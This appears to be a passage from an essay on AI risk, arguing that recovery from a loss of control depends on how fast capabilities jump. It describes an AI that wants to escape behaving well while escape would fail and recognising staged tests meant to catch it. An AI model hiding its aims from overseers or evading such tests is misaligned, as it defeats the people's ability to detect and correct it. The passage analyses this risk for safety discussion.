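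NASA was able to land other craft on Mars later because it survived the crash. Whether people could try again after a failure of control depends on how large the capability gap was when it happened. If AI improves in small steps, the first failure will probably occur in a system that people can still stop, as the failures of 2026 did. If a fast self-improvement loop makes each model far more capable than the last, developers might go directly from a system that cannot escape to one they cannot recapture.

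Small steps would not fully solve the problem. A system that wanted to escape might behave well for as long as it expected an attempt to fail, as Karnofsky suggests, and its record would then look the same as that of a system with no wish to escape. Developers could try to tell the two apart by examining their internals or by staging convincing opportunities to misbehave. But a more capable system would probably be better at recognising a staged opportunity, so the tests would become less reliable as the consequences of a mistake became more serious.
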